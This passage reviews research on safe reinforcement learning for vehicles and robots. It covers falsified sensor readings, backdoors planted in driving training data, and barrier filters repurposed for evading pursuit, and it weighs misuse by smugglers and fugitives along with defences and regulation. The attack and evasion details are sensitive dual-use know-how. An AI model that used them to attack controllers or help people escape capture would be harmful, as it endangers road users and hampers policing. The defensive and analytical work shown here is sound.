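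| Robot moving to a goal | under 2% | 11.4% | 38.6% | 74.6% |
| Car driving in a circle | under 2% | 16.8% | 19.2% | 90.4% |
| Electric motor | under 1% | 21.2% | 22.4% | 46.0% |
| Simplified steered vehicle | under 1% | 23.0% | 28.8% | 46.2% |

An attacker with full knowledge knows the policy and how the system responds to each action. With limited knowledge, the attacks on safety had a large advantage only for the robot. The difference of 1.2 percentage points for the motor could easily be due to chance. Even the attacker with limited knowledge knows the safety rule, can change every sensor reading and can practise on the same kind of system. Few real attackers would have that much access, so the rates measure how fragile the policies are rather than how likely such an attack is.

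Jiang and colleagues suggest two defences but do not test them. One is to train the policy against false readings so that it learns to act safely despite them. The other is to use a model of the system to identify dangerous states and stop the system before it reaches one. This defence needs an accurate model and at least some readings that the attacker has not changed.

A filter can also allow for false readings by adding a safety margin. If the measured gap may be wrong by up to 4 metres, a filter that receives a reading of 40 metres should act as if the gap were 36. In the car-following example, it would require braking at 2.8 m/s² instead of 0.56. This restores the guarantee for errors of up to 4 metres, if the speed readings are correct. However, it makes the car more cautious on every trip, even when nobody is attacking it. Cano Córdoba's shields for delayed observations similarly permit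 only actions that are safe in every state the car could be in.

An attacker might also change the commands that the controller sends to the brakes or steering. If a filter approves gentle braking but the attacker replaces that command with one to accelerate, the filter cannot prevent a collision. To detect this, a separate system can compare the car's movement with the approved command and apply the brakes if they don't match. That system needs its own connection to the brakes, or the attacker could change its commands too.

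### Attacks and defences in driving

*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, reviews 86 studies of attacks on RL and defences against them. It classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attack on integrity makes the system do something its owner did not intend, such as steering the wrong way in a turn. An attack on availability stops the system from working properly, and an attack on privacy steals the policy or information about its training data. Some attackers interfere with training, while others can only attack a finished policy.

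A self-driving car gives attackers several places to interfere, and each calls for different defences:

| What the attacker changes | Possible effect on the car | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Training data or software | It learns a harmful response | Check where data and software come from, and remove suspicious examples |
| Sensor readings | It misjudges its surroundings | Compare different sensors, and train with false readings |
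| Messages from other vehicles | It reacts to traffic that isn't there | Verify the sender, and compare messages with the car's own sensors |
| Commands inside the car | It does something the policy did not choose | Protect the internal network, and monitor the car's actual movement |

Demontis and colleagues also list defences that change the policy itself. Regularisation can make the policy less likely to change its action sharply when its observations differ slightly. An ensemble combines several policies, so an attacker may have to fool more than one. Game-theoretic defences treat the attacker as an opponent that adapts to the controller. No single method protects every part of the car. Comparing radar with camera images, for example, does not prevent a harmful response that the policy learned in training.

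### Backdoors in training data

Companies that develop self-driving cars often pay outside firms to label their training data. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied what could happen if someone at such a firm tampered with the data. They planted a backdoor that made a simulated car brake or turn left suddenly when nearby vehicles moved in a particular pattern. The attacker would not need access to the car's sensors, because the trigger is the behaviour of real vehicles around it.

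With about 10% of the training data altered, the poisoned car still completed every test drive on the easiest roads when the trigger was absent. When the trigger was present, the car failed in 90% to 100% of drives, depending on the pattern. On the hardest roads, it failed in 56% to 100% of drives with the trigger. Without the trigger, it failed in 21% to 33% of drives there, compared with 18% for a clean car, so careful testing might give some warning. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that policies trained with safe RL can carry backdoors too.

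Chen and colleagues tested two defences. Smoothing the recorded movements before training reduced the rate of failures caused by sudden braking from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but the sudden left turn still caused a failure every time. The other defence limits how strongly unusual examples can affect training and adds random noise. It did not reduce the failure rate, probably because the altered examples did not stand out enough.

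Checking the data by hand may work better when an attacker has altered this much of it. If 10% of the recorded drives are poisoned, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. The inspector must still recognise that a sudden turn is suspicious, and a smaller share of altered drives would be harder to find. Developers can also put an independently built filter between the policy and the controls. The filter checks every action, so it can block a sudden turn that would cause a collision, regardless of why the policy proposed it. This fails if the attacker can also falsify the filter's sensor readings.

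### The difference between attack and misuse

In all these attacks, someone makes a controller unsafe against its owner's wishes, whereas in misuse the wrongdoer owns the controller and wants it to work as designed. For example, a smuggler who programs an uncrewed boat to avoid patrol vessels doesn't need to falsify its sensors or poison its training data.

These defences can also protect people who use controllers to do harm. Training a controller with false sensor readings protects a family car from an attacker, but it could protect a smuggler's boat from police who try to confuse its sensors. Checking the training data likewise protects the controller's owner, whatever they plan to do with it.

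The attack by Jiang and colleagues also shows how easily safe RL can be used to make a system unsafe. An attacker who doesn't know how the system responds to its controls trains a second policy on the reverse of the original safety rule, so that it learns to reach the states the first policy avoids. The owner can misuse safe RL without this reversal by choosing different states to avoid. Such a controller would not count as compromised under the security categories that Demontis and colleagues use. It does what its owner intends, it works properly and nobody has stolen its data, so its integrity, availability and privacy are all intact.

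## How collision avoidance becomes capture avoidance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for a Robot Being Pursued*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2022) treated capture as an unsafe state, but their aim was to keep a self-driving car safe near an aggressive, unpredictable driver. They modelled the driver as a pursuer because, in the worst case, such a driver would deliberately try to hit the car.

In a pursuit-evasion game, the pursuer wins by coming within a set capture distance of the evader, and the evader wins by preventing this. Cao and colleagues used small robots instead of cars. The evader, which stands in for the self-driving car, can move in any direction at once. The pursuer has two wheels and steers by turning them at different speeds. A third robot acts as a moving obstacle. The evader can't just flee, because it has to reach a randomly chosen destination without touching the obstacle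 or letting the pursuer get too close.

### One formula for an obstacle and a pursuer

An RL policy steers the evader towards its destination, and a control barrier function (CBF) filter corrects the policy's actions. The filter uses one barrier for the obstacle and one for the pursuer:

$$h_{\text{obstacle}} = \lVert p_{\text{evader}} - p_{\text{obstacle}} \rVert - d_{\text{collision}}$$

$$h_{\text{pursuer}} = \lVert p_{\text{evader}} - p_{\text{pursuer}} \rVert - d_{\text{capture}}$$

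Here p is a position, and the double bars mean the distance between two positions. Each barrier is therefore a distance minus a threshold, and both thresholds are 0.2 metres. In both cases, the filter limits how fast h may fall, using the CBF condition described earlier. Apart from the label, only the numbers differ:

| | Obstacle | Pursuer |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Rate constant κ | 1.0 per second | 1.2 per second |
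| Speed of the other robot | 0.02 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| Speed of the evader | 0.1574 m/s | 0.1574 m/s |

The policy earns 1,000 points for coming within 5 centimetres of the destination and otherwise loses a little at each step, in proportion to the remaining distance. The reward does not depend on the pursuer, so only the filter enforces the capture distance. An owner who wanted to avoid capture would therefore not need to design a reward for fleeing.

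None of the 200 training episodes ended in a capture or a collision. The true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% per episode, by the formula used earlier for crash-free driving. Cao and colleagues then show one run in simulation and one with real robots. The destination was 2.5 metres away, with the obstacle directly in the way, and the pursuer started 1.12 metres from the evader. The evader arrived safely both times. In the run with real robots, the filter corrected the policy several times to avoid the obstacle. That single run shows that the system can work outside simulation, but it gives little evidence of how often the system would fail.

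### Where the guarantee fails

Cao and colleagues present their barrier as a guarantee against capture whenever escape is possible. A CBF provides a guarantee only if the evader always has an action that satisfies the CBF's condition. When the obstacle is the only thing to avoid, the evader always has such an action, because it moves almost eight times as fast as the obstacle and can always increase the distance between them.

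The pursuer is faster than the evader. If it heads straight at the evader, the evader can do no better than move straight away, and the gap still shrinks by 0.2 − 0.1574 = 0.0426 metres per second. The condition then becomes

$$0.1574 - 0.2 \ge -1.2\,h_{\text{pursuer}}, \quad \text{so} \quad h_{\text{pursuer}} \ge \frac{0.0426}{1.2} \approx 0.036\ \text{m}$$

Once the margin falls below 3.6 centimetres, no direction satisfies the condition, so the filter's optimisation has no solution. If the pursuer keeps heading straight at the evader, it captures the evader within another 0.8 seconds.

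No constant makes the condition satisfiable everywhere, although Cao and colleagues say that a suitable one makes it satisfiable. At the boundary, where h is zero, the condition does not allow the gap to shrink further, whatever the constant. Raising the constant from 1.2 to 12 would shrink the zone where the condition cannot be satisfied to 3.6 millimetres, but it would also let the evader come closer to the pursuer before the filter intervenes.

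The evader can lose its chance of escape before the filter runs out of permitted actions. *Time-Optimal Motion Strategies for Capturing an Omnidirectional Evader* (Ruiz, Murrieta-Cid and Marroquin) derives the strategy that Cao and colleagues gave their pursuer. If the pursuer drives straight ahead and an evader directly in front of it dodges as well as possible, the closest they come is the starting distance times the ratio of the evader's speed to the pursuer's. Here that ratio is 0.787 and capture happens within 0.2 metres, so the pursuer can force a capture from any starting distance below 0.2 / 0.787 = 0.254 metres.

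This corresponds to a margin of 5.4 centimetres. Between 5.4 and 3.6 centimetres, the filter still finds a permitted action, but a pursuer that plays well will catch the evader. The evader is then outside its feasible set even though h is positive, like the car with weak brakes in the earlier example.

The filter does not keep the evader out of this zone either. If the margin is 10 centimetres and the pursuer is heading straight at the evader, the filter lets the gap shrink by up to 12 centimetres per second. If the policy uses this whole allowance because the evader's destination lies that way, the margin drops to 5.4 centimetres in about half a second.

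The two barriers can also conflict, even when the evader could satisfy either one alone. Suppose the pursuer is directly behind the evader with a margin of 6 centimetres, and a stationary obstacle is directly ahead with a margin of 10 centimetres. The pursuer's barrier requires the evader to move forward at 0.128 metres per second or more, but the obstacle's barrier allows at most 0.1 metres per second.

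### Why the pursuer still failed

The barrier therefore cannot be the only reason the evader escapes. The main reason is probably that the pursuer turns slowly. Each wheel has a maximum speed, so the faster the pursuer drives, the more slowly it can turn. It can only go straight at full speed, and it has to stop to turn as fast as possible. In an escape simulated by Ruiz and colleagues, the distance between the two falls to exactly the capture distance, then grows again while the pursuer turns, and this cycle repeats indefinitely.

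They also proved when such an escape is possible. Let ρ be the evader's top speed divided by the pursuer's, l the capture distance, and b the distance from the pursuer's centre to each wheel. A larger b makes the pursuer turn more slowly. Their condition for escape on open ground can be written as

$$\frac{b}{l} \ge \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho^2}$$

If this condition holds, the pursuer can force a capture only from nearby; otherwise, it can eventually force one from any starting position. The table applies the condition to a pursuer with a top speed of 0.2 metres per second and a capture distance of 0.2 metres.

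| Distance from centre to wheel | Time for a quarter turn | Lowest evader speed that allows escape |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 1.6 s | 0.157 m/s |
| 15 cm | 1.2 s | 0.169 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0.8 s | 0.182 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0.4 s | 0.194 m/s |

At 0.1574 metres per second, the evader is only just fast enough for the first row. It can escape in theory only if the pursuer's wheels are at least 19.9 centimetres from the pursuer's centre. Cao and colleagues do not give this distance. They probably took their speeds from the escape example by Ruiz and colleagues, which has the same speed ratio of 0.787 and sets b equal to l. If the wheels of their real pursuer were closer to its centre, it could eventually have caught the evader from any starting position, and the evader succeeded because it reached its destination first. The trip takes only about 16 seconds at the evader's speed.

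The starting positions also helped the evader. The pursuer began more than four times as far away as the 0.254 metres from which it could force a capture, and it was facing away from the evader. Its direction mattered less than it might seem, because a robot of this kind can also drive in reverse. The test was still not trivial, because the direct route to the destination passed within half a metre of the pursuer's starting position.

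### What decides who gets away

When both players can turn instantly, the pursuer can intercept the evader if and only if the pursuer is faster, a classical result cited in *An Asymmetric Version of the Two Car Pursuit-Evasion Game*. Limits on turning and acceleration change this. *A Dynamics Perspective of Pursuit-Evasion Games of Intelligent Agents* (2021) describes conditions under which an agile evader escapes a faster pursuer.

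The pursuer can also have the advantage. In *On the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential Game*, the evader has a minimum turning radius, as a car does, while the pursuer can change direction instantly. Whether the evader can escape then depends on where the two start. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, the evader represents a car but can move sideways, which a real car cannot do, so we can learn little from their result about how well a real car would avoid an attacker.

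According to *Constraint Conditions of Successful Capture in Multi-Pursuers vs One-Evader Games*, n pursuers can catch a faster evader if they surround it closely enough and each has more than sin(π/n) times its speed. That threshold is about 87% of the evader's speed for three pursuers and 50% for six. Having more pursuers also helped trained drones in simulation. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a pursuer that attempted a capture alone usually failed, whereas a group could make several attempts in quick succession.

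Terrain matters because an evader on open ground can keep running. *Capturing an Omnidirectional Evader in Convex Environments using a Differential Drive Robot* (2015) proves that in an enclosed area without inward corners, a two-wheeled pursuer can always catch an evader that moves freely in any direction. The pursuer does not need to be faster, and the proof gives an upper limit on the capture time.

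Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect with two equally agile simulated drones, a pursuer carrying a net and an evader. In an arena 8 metres square, the pursuer caught the evader within 10 seconds in 79% of episodes, and the evader stayed free for the full 10 seconds in only 2%. With a new pair of drones trained in an arena 40 metres square, the figures were 67% and 15%. Nearly all the remaining episodes ended because a drone crashed or left the arena.

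Each player also needs information about the other. Cao and colleagues assume that the evader knows the pursuer's exact position and heading. Escape becomes impossible at a margin of 5.4 centimetres, and an error of 5 centimetres in the position would use up almost all of that.

*On the Value of Information in a Differential Pursuit-Evasion Game*, by Becerra, Macias and Murrieta-Cid, examines what a pursuer gains from knowing the evader's current speed as well as its position. If the evader moves below its top speed, this knowledge sometimes lets the pursuer catch it sooner. In other cases, the pursuer must still plan for the evader's top speed to guarantee capture. The pursuer also needs a good strategy. Ruiz and colleagues simulated a pursuer that was twice as fast as the evader and could have forced a capture, but it failed when it simply closed the distance as fast as possible at every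 moment.

### The same learning methods serve the pursuer

The evader tries to keep the distance above a threshold, and the pursuer tries to bring it below the same threshold. A method that can solve one problem can therefore usually solve the other. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this explicit with a single equation. It describes a reach-avoid game, in which a controller tries to reach a target without breaking a constraint while an opponent tries to stop it:

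$$V(s) = \min\left\{c(s),\ \max\left\{r(s),\ \gamma \max_{u} \min_{d} V(s')\right\}\right\}$$

Here c(s) is positive while the controller satisfies the constraint, and r(s) is positive once it has reached the target. The controller chooses u to maximize the value of the next state s′, and the opponent chooses d to minimize it. The discount factor γ is below 1. If V is positive, the controller can reach the target safely whatever the opponent does.

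Li, Lee and colleagues show that two substitutions turn this equation into simpler games:

- For an evader that only has to stay free, c is the distance minus the capture distance, and r is −1 everywhere because there is no target. V is then zero where the evader can escape for ever and negative elsewhere.
- For a pursuer with nothing to avoid, r is the capture distance minus the distance, and c is 1 everywhere. V is then positive where the pursuer can force a capture and zero elsewhere.

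They use deep RL to train a neural network to estimate V. The equation gives exact answers for any γ below 1, but a small error in the network's estimate could easily hide the difference between a long-delayed capture and a permanent escape. With γ at 0.99, for example, V is about −0.007 for a capture that the evader can delay for 500 steps and 0 for a permanent escape.

The robot in Cao and colleagues' experiment has a destination, so it plays the full reach-avoid game. Hsu and colleagues point out that a system may be able to reach its target before failing, even from a state where it cannot avoid failure forever. Such a robot could therefore complete its trip even if the pursuer would eventually have caught it.

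Feng applied one learning method to both collision avoidance and pursuit. In the avoidance test, a vehicle had to stay at least 0.5 units away from a simulated person trying to collide with it. In the pursuit test, two pursuers had to come within 0.75 units of an evader that could move up to twice as fast. Both tests used distance minus a radius, which defined the danger in the first and the goal in the second. Training produces actions for both sides because the method needs a strong opponent to find the worst case.

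The pursuit test paired the learned controllers with a standard planner that chooses actions by simulating many possibilities. The table gives the share of trials the pursuers won, including those in which the evader hit a wall or an obstacle.

| | Evader using the planner | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuers using the planner | 36% | 0% |
| Learned pursuers | 88% | 42% |

Learning helped both the evader and the pursuers. The learned evader escaped the standard pursuers in all 50 trials, but learned pursuers caught it in 42% of their trials. Part of the pursuers' improvement may come from teamwork, since the standard pursuers each planned alone. In about 1% of the 20,000 collision-avoidance runs, the method's learned safety values indicated that the vehicle would stay safe, but it collided.

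Pursuers also need collision avoidance, because an evader may lure them into obstacles. In *Reinforcement learning in pursuit-evasion differential game*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine a learned pursuit strategy with a control barrier function (CBF) that keeps the pursuer away from moving obstacles. A third component compensates for disturbances such as wind. They tested the design only in simulation, and their analysis assumes that the evader's total control effort over time is finite, which would not hold if the evader kept manoeuvring hard indefinitely.

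Gavin and colleagues trained their two drones with the same algorithm, PPO, and gave them largely opposite rewards. The pursuer gained 10 points for a catch and the evader lost 10, while either drone lost 30 points for crashing or leaving the arena. Training took about an hour and a half on one graphics card. The pursuer was good at catching the evader it had trained against but adapted poorly to other behaviour. In the large arena, it caught a hovering drone in only 21% of episodes, while a simple rule of flying straight at the target succeeded every time.

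They also flew the pursuer as a real drone in an 8-metre indoor arena, where it caught the evader seven times in 28 seconds without crashing. The evader was simulated, and a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so the flight did not test whether a drone could find and follow a fast target with its own sensors.

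## Whether safe learning would help wrongdoers escape

None of the pursuit experiments tested whether safe RL would help a real smuggler or fugitive get away. Researchers chose the speeds, the arena and the capture distance, whereas a real fugitive chooses when and where to run. Researchers have also written little about the question. Most of the published debate is in impact statements, the passages on benefits and harms that conferences and journals ask for at the end of a paper. Many are only a sentence or two long.

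### What researchers write about misuse

Many papers report no possible harm. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which turns a shield into decision trees that people can read, reports no foreseeable harmful use or negative effect on society. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), a theoretical paper, states that its work has no societal impact. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rates the risk of harmful exploitation as minimal, and *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* includes a stock sentence saying that no consequences need highlighting.

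Other papers list only benefits. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) predicts fewer accidents involving self-driving cars, delivery drones and industrial robots. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says safer controllers could protect lives and property, and states in its conference checklist that the method cannot be misused.

A few papers go further, including *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), which presents REVEL, a method that improves a shield during training while proving each version safe. Its statement warns that misuse could have severe consequences, but the misuse it describes is accidental. A user who describes the surroundings or the safety rule wrongly may trust a guarantee that doesn't hold. Something similar happened in Sisask and colleagues' driving simulation, where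 cars drove round the stop line meant to hold them at a red light.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) says that a malicious user could take methods for keeping agents to their intended goals and use them to pursue harmful goals. *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (Li and Zitnik, 2025) warns of vehicles that target people. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) notes a dual-use risk in generating dangerous traffic situations, but stresses that its work is defensive and stays in simulation.

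None of these statements is about escape from capture. Yet by 2022 Cao and colleagues had built a robot that avoids capture, to help protect self-driving cars from aggressive drivers.

### A test based on the path to harm

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has a checklist, reprinted in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that says authors should point out any "direct path" from their work to a harmful application. For example, a paper that improves image generators should mention deepfakes, because better generators make better deepfakes. A paper on a general algorithm for training neural networks need not mention them, although the algorithm would also help someone train a deepfake generator faster.

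By this test, most safe RL papers don't need to discuss fugitives. A better solver for constrained Markov decision processes is like the general training algorithm. Someone using it to escape would still need a vehicle, sensors that detect the police, a realistic simulation of a chase and a definition of capture. A paper with a working controller that keeps a robot away from a pursuer is easier to misuse, because it supplies the definition of capture and part of the simulation.

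The test has no fixed threshold, however, and it covers only one paper at a time. Ten papers could each remove one obstacle to misuse even if none of them has a direct path to it. The checklist also covers harm from errors, from misuse, and from a technology that is "being used as intended and functioning correctly". An author who thinks only about failures would miss the harm from a smuggler's boat that avoids patrol vessels, because the boat is working as its owner intends.

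Some authors also seem not to have applied the test. Under the checklist, authors who answer "not applicable" should explain why their work has no societal impact. The explanation in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* repeats the checklist's definition of that answer word for word. The authors may well be right that their theorems are harmless, but they don't say why.

### Does safer training change the finished machine?

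Daneshmand and colleagues call SafeExplorer, their method for reducing falls during training, dual-use only "in the trivial sense" in which any improvement in robot control is. In their view, the method makes training safer but does not change what a finished policy can do. They also foresee no misuse that wasn't already possible with the standard algorithms, simulator and robot they built on.

This is a good argument about methods that engineers use in training and then remove. If two drones carry the same finished policy, anyone chasing them would notice no difference, even if one drone crashed less often while learning it.

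The argument does not cover safety components that stay active in use, such as SafeExplorer's backup controller. Daneshmand and colleagues describe the controller as a permanent fallback, and the four-legged Go1 robot lost about 11% of its reward without it. The finished policies also differed. With the backup switched off, the Ant robot trained with SafeExplorer scored about 3,100 points, compared with about 300 for the one trained with plain PPO. The PPO network could in principle represent the same behaviour as the SafeExplorer network, but it did not learn that behaviour in the training time allowed.

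Filters affect the finished machine even more directly, because they can change where it is able to go. In one task in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated robot has to pass through small openings in two rotating circular walls to reach the centre. An older shield, which only moves the robot away from danger, kept pushing it back from the first opening, and the average score was −0.9. The paper's own shield plans a few steps ahead and looks for a safe action that also makes progress, and its average score was 13.0. Three safe or penalty-based RL methods without a shield all scored below zero. According to the paper, this planning can be used with a finished policy regardless of how it was trained.

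Even a method used only in training can save a wrongdoer money. Daneshmand and colleagues list less damage to hardware and cheaper experiments among the benefits of their work. These benefits would matter as much to a smuggler with only two boats as to a university with equally few robots.

### How neutral the methods are

The usual case for concern is that a user can replace "collision" with "capture". How much work this takes depends on the method.

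With a control barrier function, someone has to write a formula for the distance to the pursuer and choose its constants. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* replaces the formula with judgements. An evaluator labels stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe, and a network learns a constraint cost from the labels. In one comparison, the method used about 1,950 judgements. At ten seconds each, that would take a person less than six hours, although in the experiments a program supplied the labels. The learned cost can also be reused on another machine, and the researchers took one learned with a simple simulated robot and used it unchanged to train a four-legged robot. In a task that required staying inside a boundary, the four-legged robot broke the limit in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% for a robot trained with the true cost, but it earned about a quarter less reward.

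Li and Zitnik make the change easier still. Their network, RADT, receives a goal and a list of regions to avoid as part of its input, so a user can alter both after training. It learns from recordings of random movement, as follows:

1. The method takes a recorded path and treats the place where it ended as the goal.
2. It makes two copies of the path. To one it adds imaginary regions that the path happened to miss, and labels this copy 1. To the other it adds regions that the path crossed, and labels it 0.
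3. The network learns to predict the next action from the goal, the regions, the label and the path so far.
4. In use, the label is always 1, so the network chooses actions typical of paths that missed their regions.

RADT can handle more regions than it was trained on, and regions of different sizes. In one such test, its normalised cost was 35.7% lower than that of the best competing method, even though the researchers had retrained that method for the new regions. The warning about vehicles that target people follows from this design, because a user could enter a person's position as the goal.

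Marking a police car as a region to avoid would probably work less well. The method adds the regions after recording the robot's movements, so the regions don't react to the robot. The network therefore can't learn from this data that police may speed up, cut a corner or call for help.

This points to a more general limit on neutrality. Many filters, including the one by Selim and colleagues, rely on the car being safe from a collision once it stops, so they only have to check its motion until then. A car fleeing the police would be caught if it stopped, so its filter must verify that it can keep moving for as long as the chase lasts, whatever the pursuers do to stop it. As the pursuit games showed, this is impossible from many starting positions, although a destination such as a border or a hidden garage makes the problem easier.

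### A careful car is easy to stop

A fugitive also needs to decide whether to keep ordinary collision avoidance. If the car avoids all contact with other vehicles, police can use this to stop it.

The car-following filter described earlier, which requires a gap of at least 1.8 seconds' travel, would force a fleeing car to slow down behind a braking police car even if the policy outputs full acceleration throughout. For example, both cars might be travelling at 20 m/s, with the fleeing car exactly 36 metres behind, when the police car starts to slow by 2 m/s every second. The police car stops after ten seconds, and about 15 seconds after the braking starts, the fleeing car is moving at less than 1 km/h.

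A second police car alongside would prevent the car from changing lanes. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield for a two-lane highway forbids a lane change whenever another vehicle is beside the car. The full shield is a table with 3,553 entries, but a decision tree with nine nodes is enough to show when it intervenes. Such a tree is meant to help engineers and users understand the car, but it would also show pursuers how to box the car in.

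The owner can remove the collision rule and let the car ram its way out. The car then loses the protection safe RL was meant to provide, and may be too damaged to continue. The owner could instead forbid only collisions that would disable the car, but that requires a model of which impacts the car can withstand, which is harder to build than a rule against all contact.

### How much it would add

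Daneshmand and colleagues took their versions of CPO and Lagrangian PPO from OmniSafe, a public software library, and anyone else can do the same. Those who see little risk can therefore also argue that wrongdoers already have what they need, and that one more paper adds only its own improvement. As with the direct-path test, however, people could use this reasoning to excuse every paper in turn without judging the field as a whole.

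The stronger guarantees also need models that a fugitive is unlikely to have. For REVEL, researchers wrote a worst-case model of each system by hand. In a task where a simulated robot goes round an obstacle, updating the shield took 7.7 hours of computation and updating the neural network took 1.2. The planning shield for the rotating walls needs a model that predicts every movement exactly, and nobody can supply such a model of what the police will do next. When that shield intervened, planning took 0.4 seconds on average, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 12 metres, though faster code would shorten the delay.

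However, criminals can manage with much weaker guarantees than carmakers. A trafficker may accept losing one cargo in ten as a business expense, though a robotaxi with that failure rate would be useless. In simulation, the drone filter described earlier roughly halved the failures at 7 m/s. The remaining failure rate would rule out a passenger service, but a smuggler flying contraband through a forest would lose about half as many drones.

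That benefit comes from avoiding obstacles such as trees, not from evading pursuit. For most criminal uses, a vehicle that reliably reaches its destination without a crew is probably more useful than one that can outmanoeuvre a patrol. Reliable crewless delivery would also be the hardest use to restrict without affecting legitimate ones, because delivery companies want the same thing.

### Whether pursuers gain as much

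Police can use the same methods, and the learned pursuers in the experiments improved along with the learned evaders. The safety part may even be more useful to police than to a fugitive, whose controller may ignore bystanders altogether. Police have a duty to protect bystanders and often break off car chases that become too dangerous. A pursuing vehicle that could follow closely without endangering anyone would remove one of a fugitive's main advantages.

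However, a smuggler needs only one good boat on one night, while a coastguard needs enough boats and sensors to cover the whole coast every night. Many of these cases depend on whether the coastguard detects the smuggler in time, because a controller that helps both boats equally in a chase makes no difference if no patrol is near enough to start one.

Pursuers can also make the evader's skill irrelevant by waiting at the destination, blocking the only road or following from the air until the evader runs out of fuel. Police may also be more willing to disable a vehicle by force if nobody is on board.

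### Whether publication helps defenders

Researchers who publish attacks on learned controllers usually argue that defenders need to know about them. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), which describes how to manipulate a trained controller's actions, acknowledges that others could use the method maliciously. It expresses hope that awareness of the weakness will lead to algorithms with built-in safety mechanisms, and that its discussion of training against such attacks will discourage attempts.

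The argument for publishing weaknesses is convincing when readers can fix them. A carmaker that reads about an attack on steering commands can protect its cars before criminals try it. The argument is weaker for evasion, because the police cannot modify a smuggler's boat. They can only learn how such a boat is likely to behave, and its owner can change the filter's constants or replace the filter.

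Publication still helps the police in one way. If they know that commercial cars keep a 1.8-second gap and will not change lanes beside another vehicle, they can stop a stolen car by driving in front of it, because most thieves would not be able to rewrite its software.

### Forecasts and cases

The idea that driverless cars could help criminals predates most research on safe RL for driving. In July 2014 the *Guardian* published parts of an FBI report obtained through a public records request. The FBI predicted that driverless cars would leave criminals' hands and eyes free for other tasks, which the newspaper illustrated with a suspect shooting at pursuers from a car that drives itself. The FBI also mentioned the use of cars as weapons. It expected police to benefit too, since a self-driving patrol car would be less likely to lose sight of a vehicle it was following.

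The forecast was about automation in general, and a conventional driving program would free a criminal's hands just as well as a learned one. The forecast did not predict that safety constraints would make a car harder to catch. A robotaxi that kept to the speed limit and stopped at red lights would make a poor getaway car.

In July 2025 the Colombian navy announced that it had seized an uncrewed, low-lying vessel off the country's Caribbean coast. The vessel had a Starlink satellite antenna and carried no drugs. The navy believed that traffickers were testing it and estimated that it could have carried about 1.5 tonnes of cocaine.

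Nothing in the navy's announcement suggests that the vessel used a learned safety method. A satellite link lets a person on land steer by camera, and an ordinary autopilot can follow a route across open water. The vessel's protection was that it was hard to see. Without a crew, there is also nobody on board to arrest or question, whatever software steers the vessel. The navy still caught it, so the case shows that traffickers are interested in uncrewed vessels but not that these vessels escape more often.

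*The Unmanned Future(s)*, a December 2025 report from Europol's Innovation Lab, covers how drones, driverless vehicles and robots could change crime and policing by 2035, for example through hijacked machines or drone attacks. It also covers how investigators would find out whether a driverless car had caused harm by accident or on purpose. The report is largely speculative and gives no evidence that criminals have used safe RL.

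Armed forces have shown a more direct interest in the research. The US Office of Naval Research helped to fund REVEL and the reachability method by Ganai and colleagues, and a US Air Force contract also supported REVEL. DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, helped to fund *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. The researchers tested all three methods on standard simulated tasks, such as keeping a robot away from obstacles. The funding shows that military organisations think the methods may be useful, but it doesn't show that they have put them into weapons.

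In 2023, learned controllers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The X-62A had conventional flight limits and safety pilots on board who could switch the software off, so the flights do not show how well learned safety would work alone.

Older military safety systems did not need learning. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have had a system that takes control and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has lost consciousness. Engineers built this backup controller from a model of the aircraft and a map of the terrain. When a system's dynamics are well known, a state or a well-funded group can get much of the benefit of safe RL without using RL.

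### What restrictions would cost

Governments could try to restrict the methods, the vehicles or the ways people use them. The costs to ordinary safety research differ widely.

Export controls already cover some of the vehicles. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate controls on dual-use goods, lists drones that can fly beyond their operator's sight for an hour or more, along with certain uncrewed underwater vehicles. It exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, so it generally doesn't cover published safe RL algorithms.

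Ending that exemption for safe RL would hurt researchers long before it hurt smugglers. The SafeExplorer team works in Montreal and Munich, and might need a licence to exchange code or admit a foreign student to the project. Since the main algorithms have been public for years, the restriction would mostly slow improvements, including those that prevent crashes. Controls on finished vehicles and specialised sensors are easier to justify, because these are physical goods that customs officers can inspect and smugglers cannot download.

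New laws give police some power over driverless cars. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets police stop and seize these cars. In California, rules that took effect in July 2026 let an officer issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Companies must also direct their cars to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes of a request.

These powers place little burden on research. Engineers must teach a car to recognise a police signal and find a suitable place to stop, which they should do anyway, and they can treat failure to stop as one more constraint violation. But the laws work through licensed companies, so they would help against someone who hires or steals a robotaxi but would do little against someone who builds a vehicle at home.

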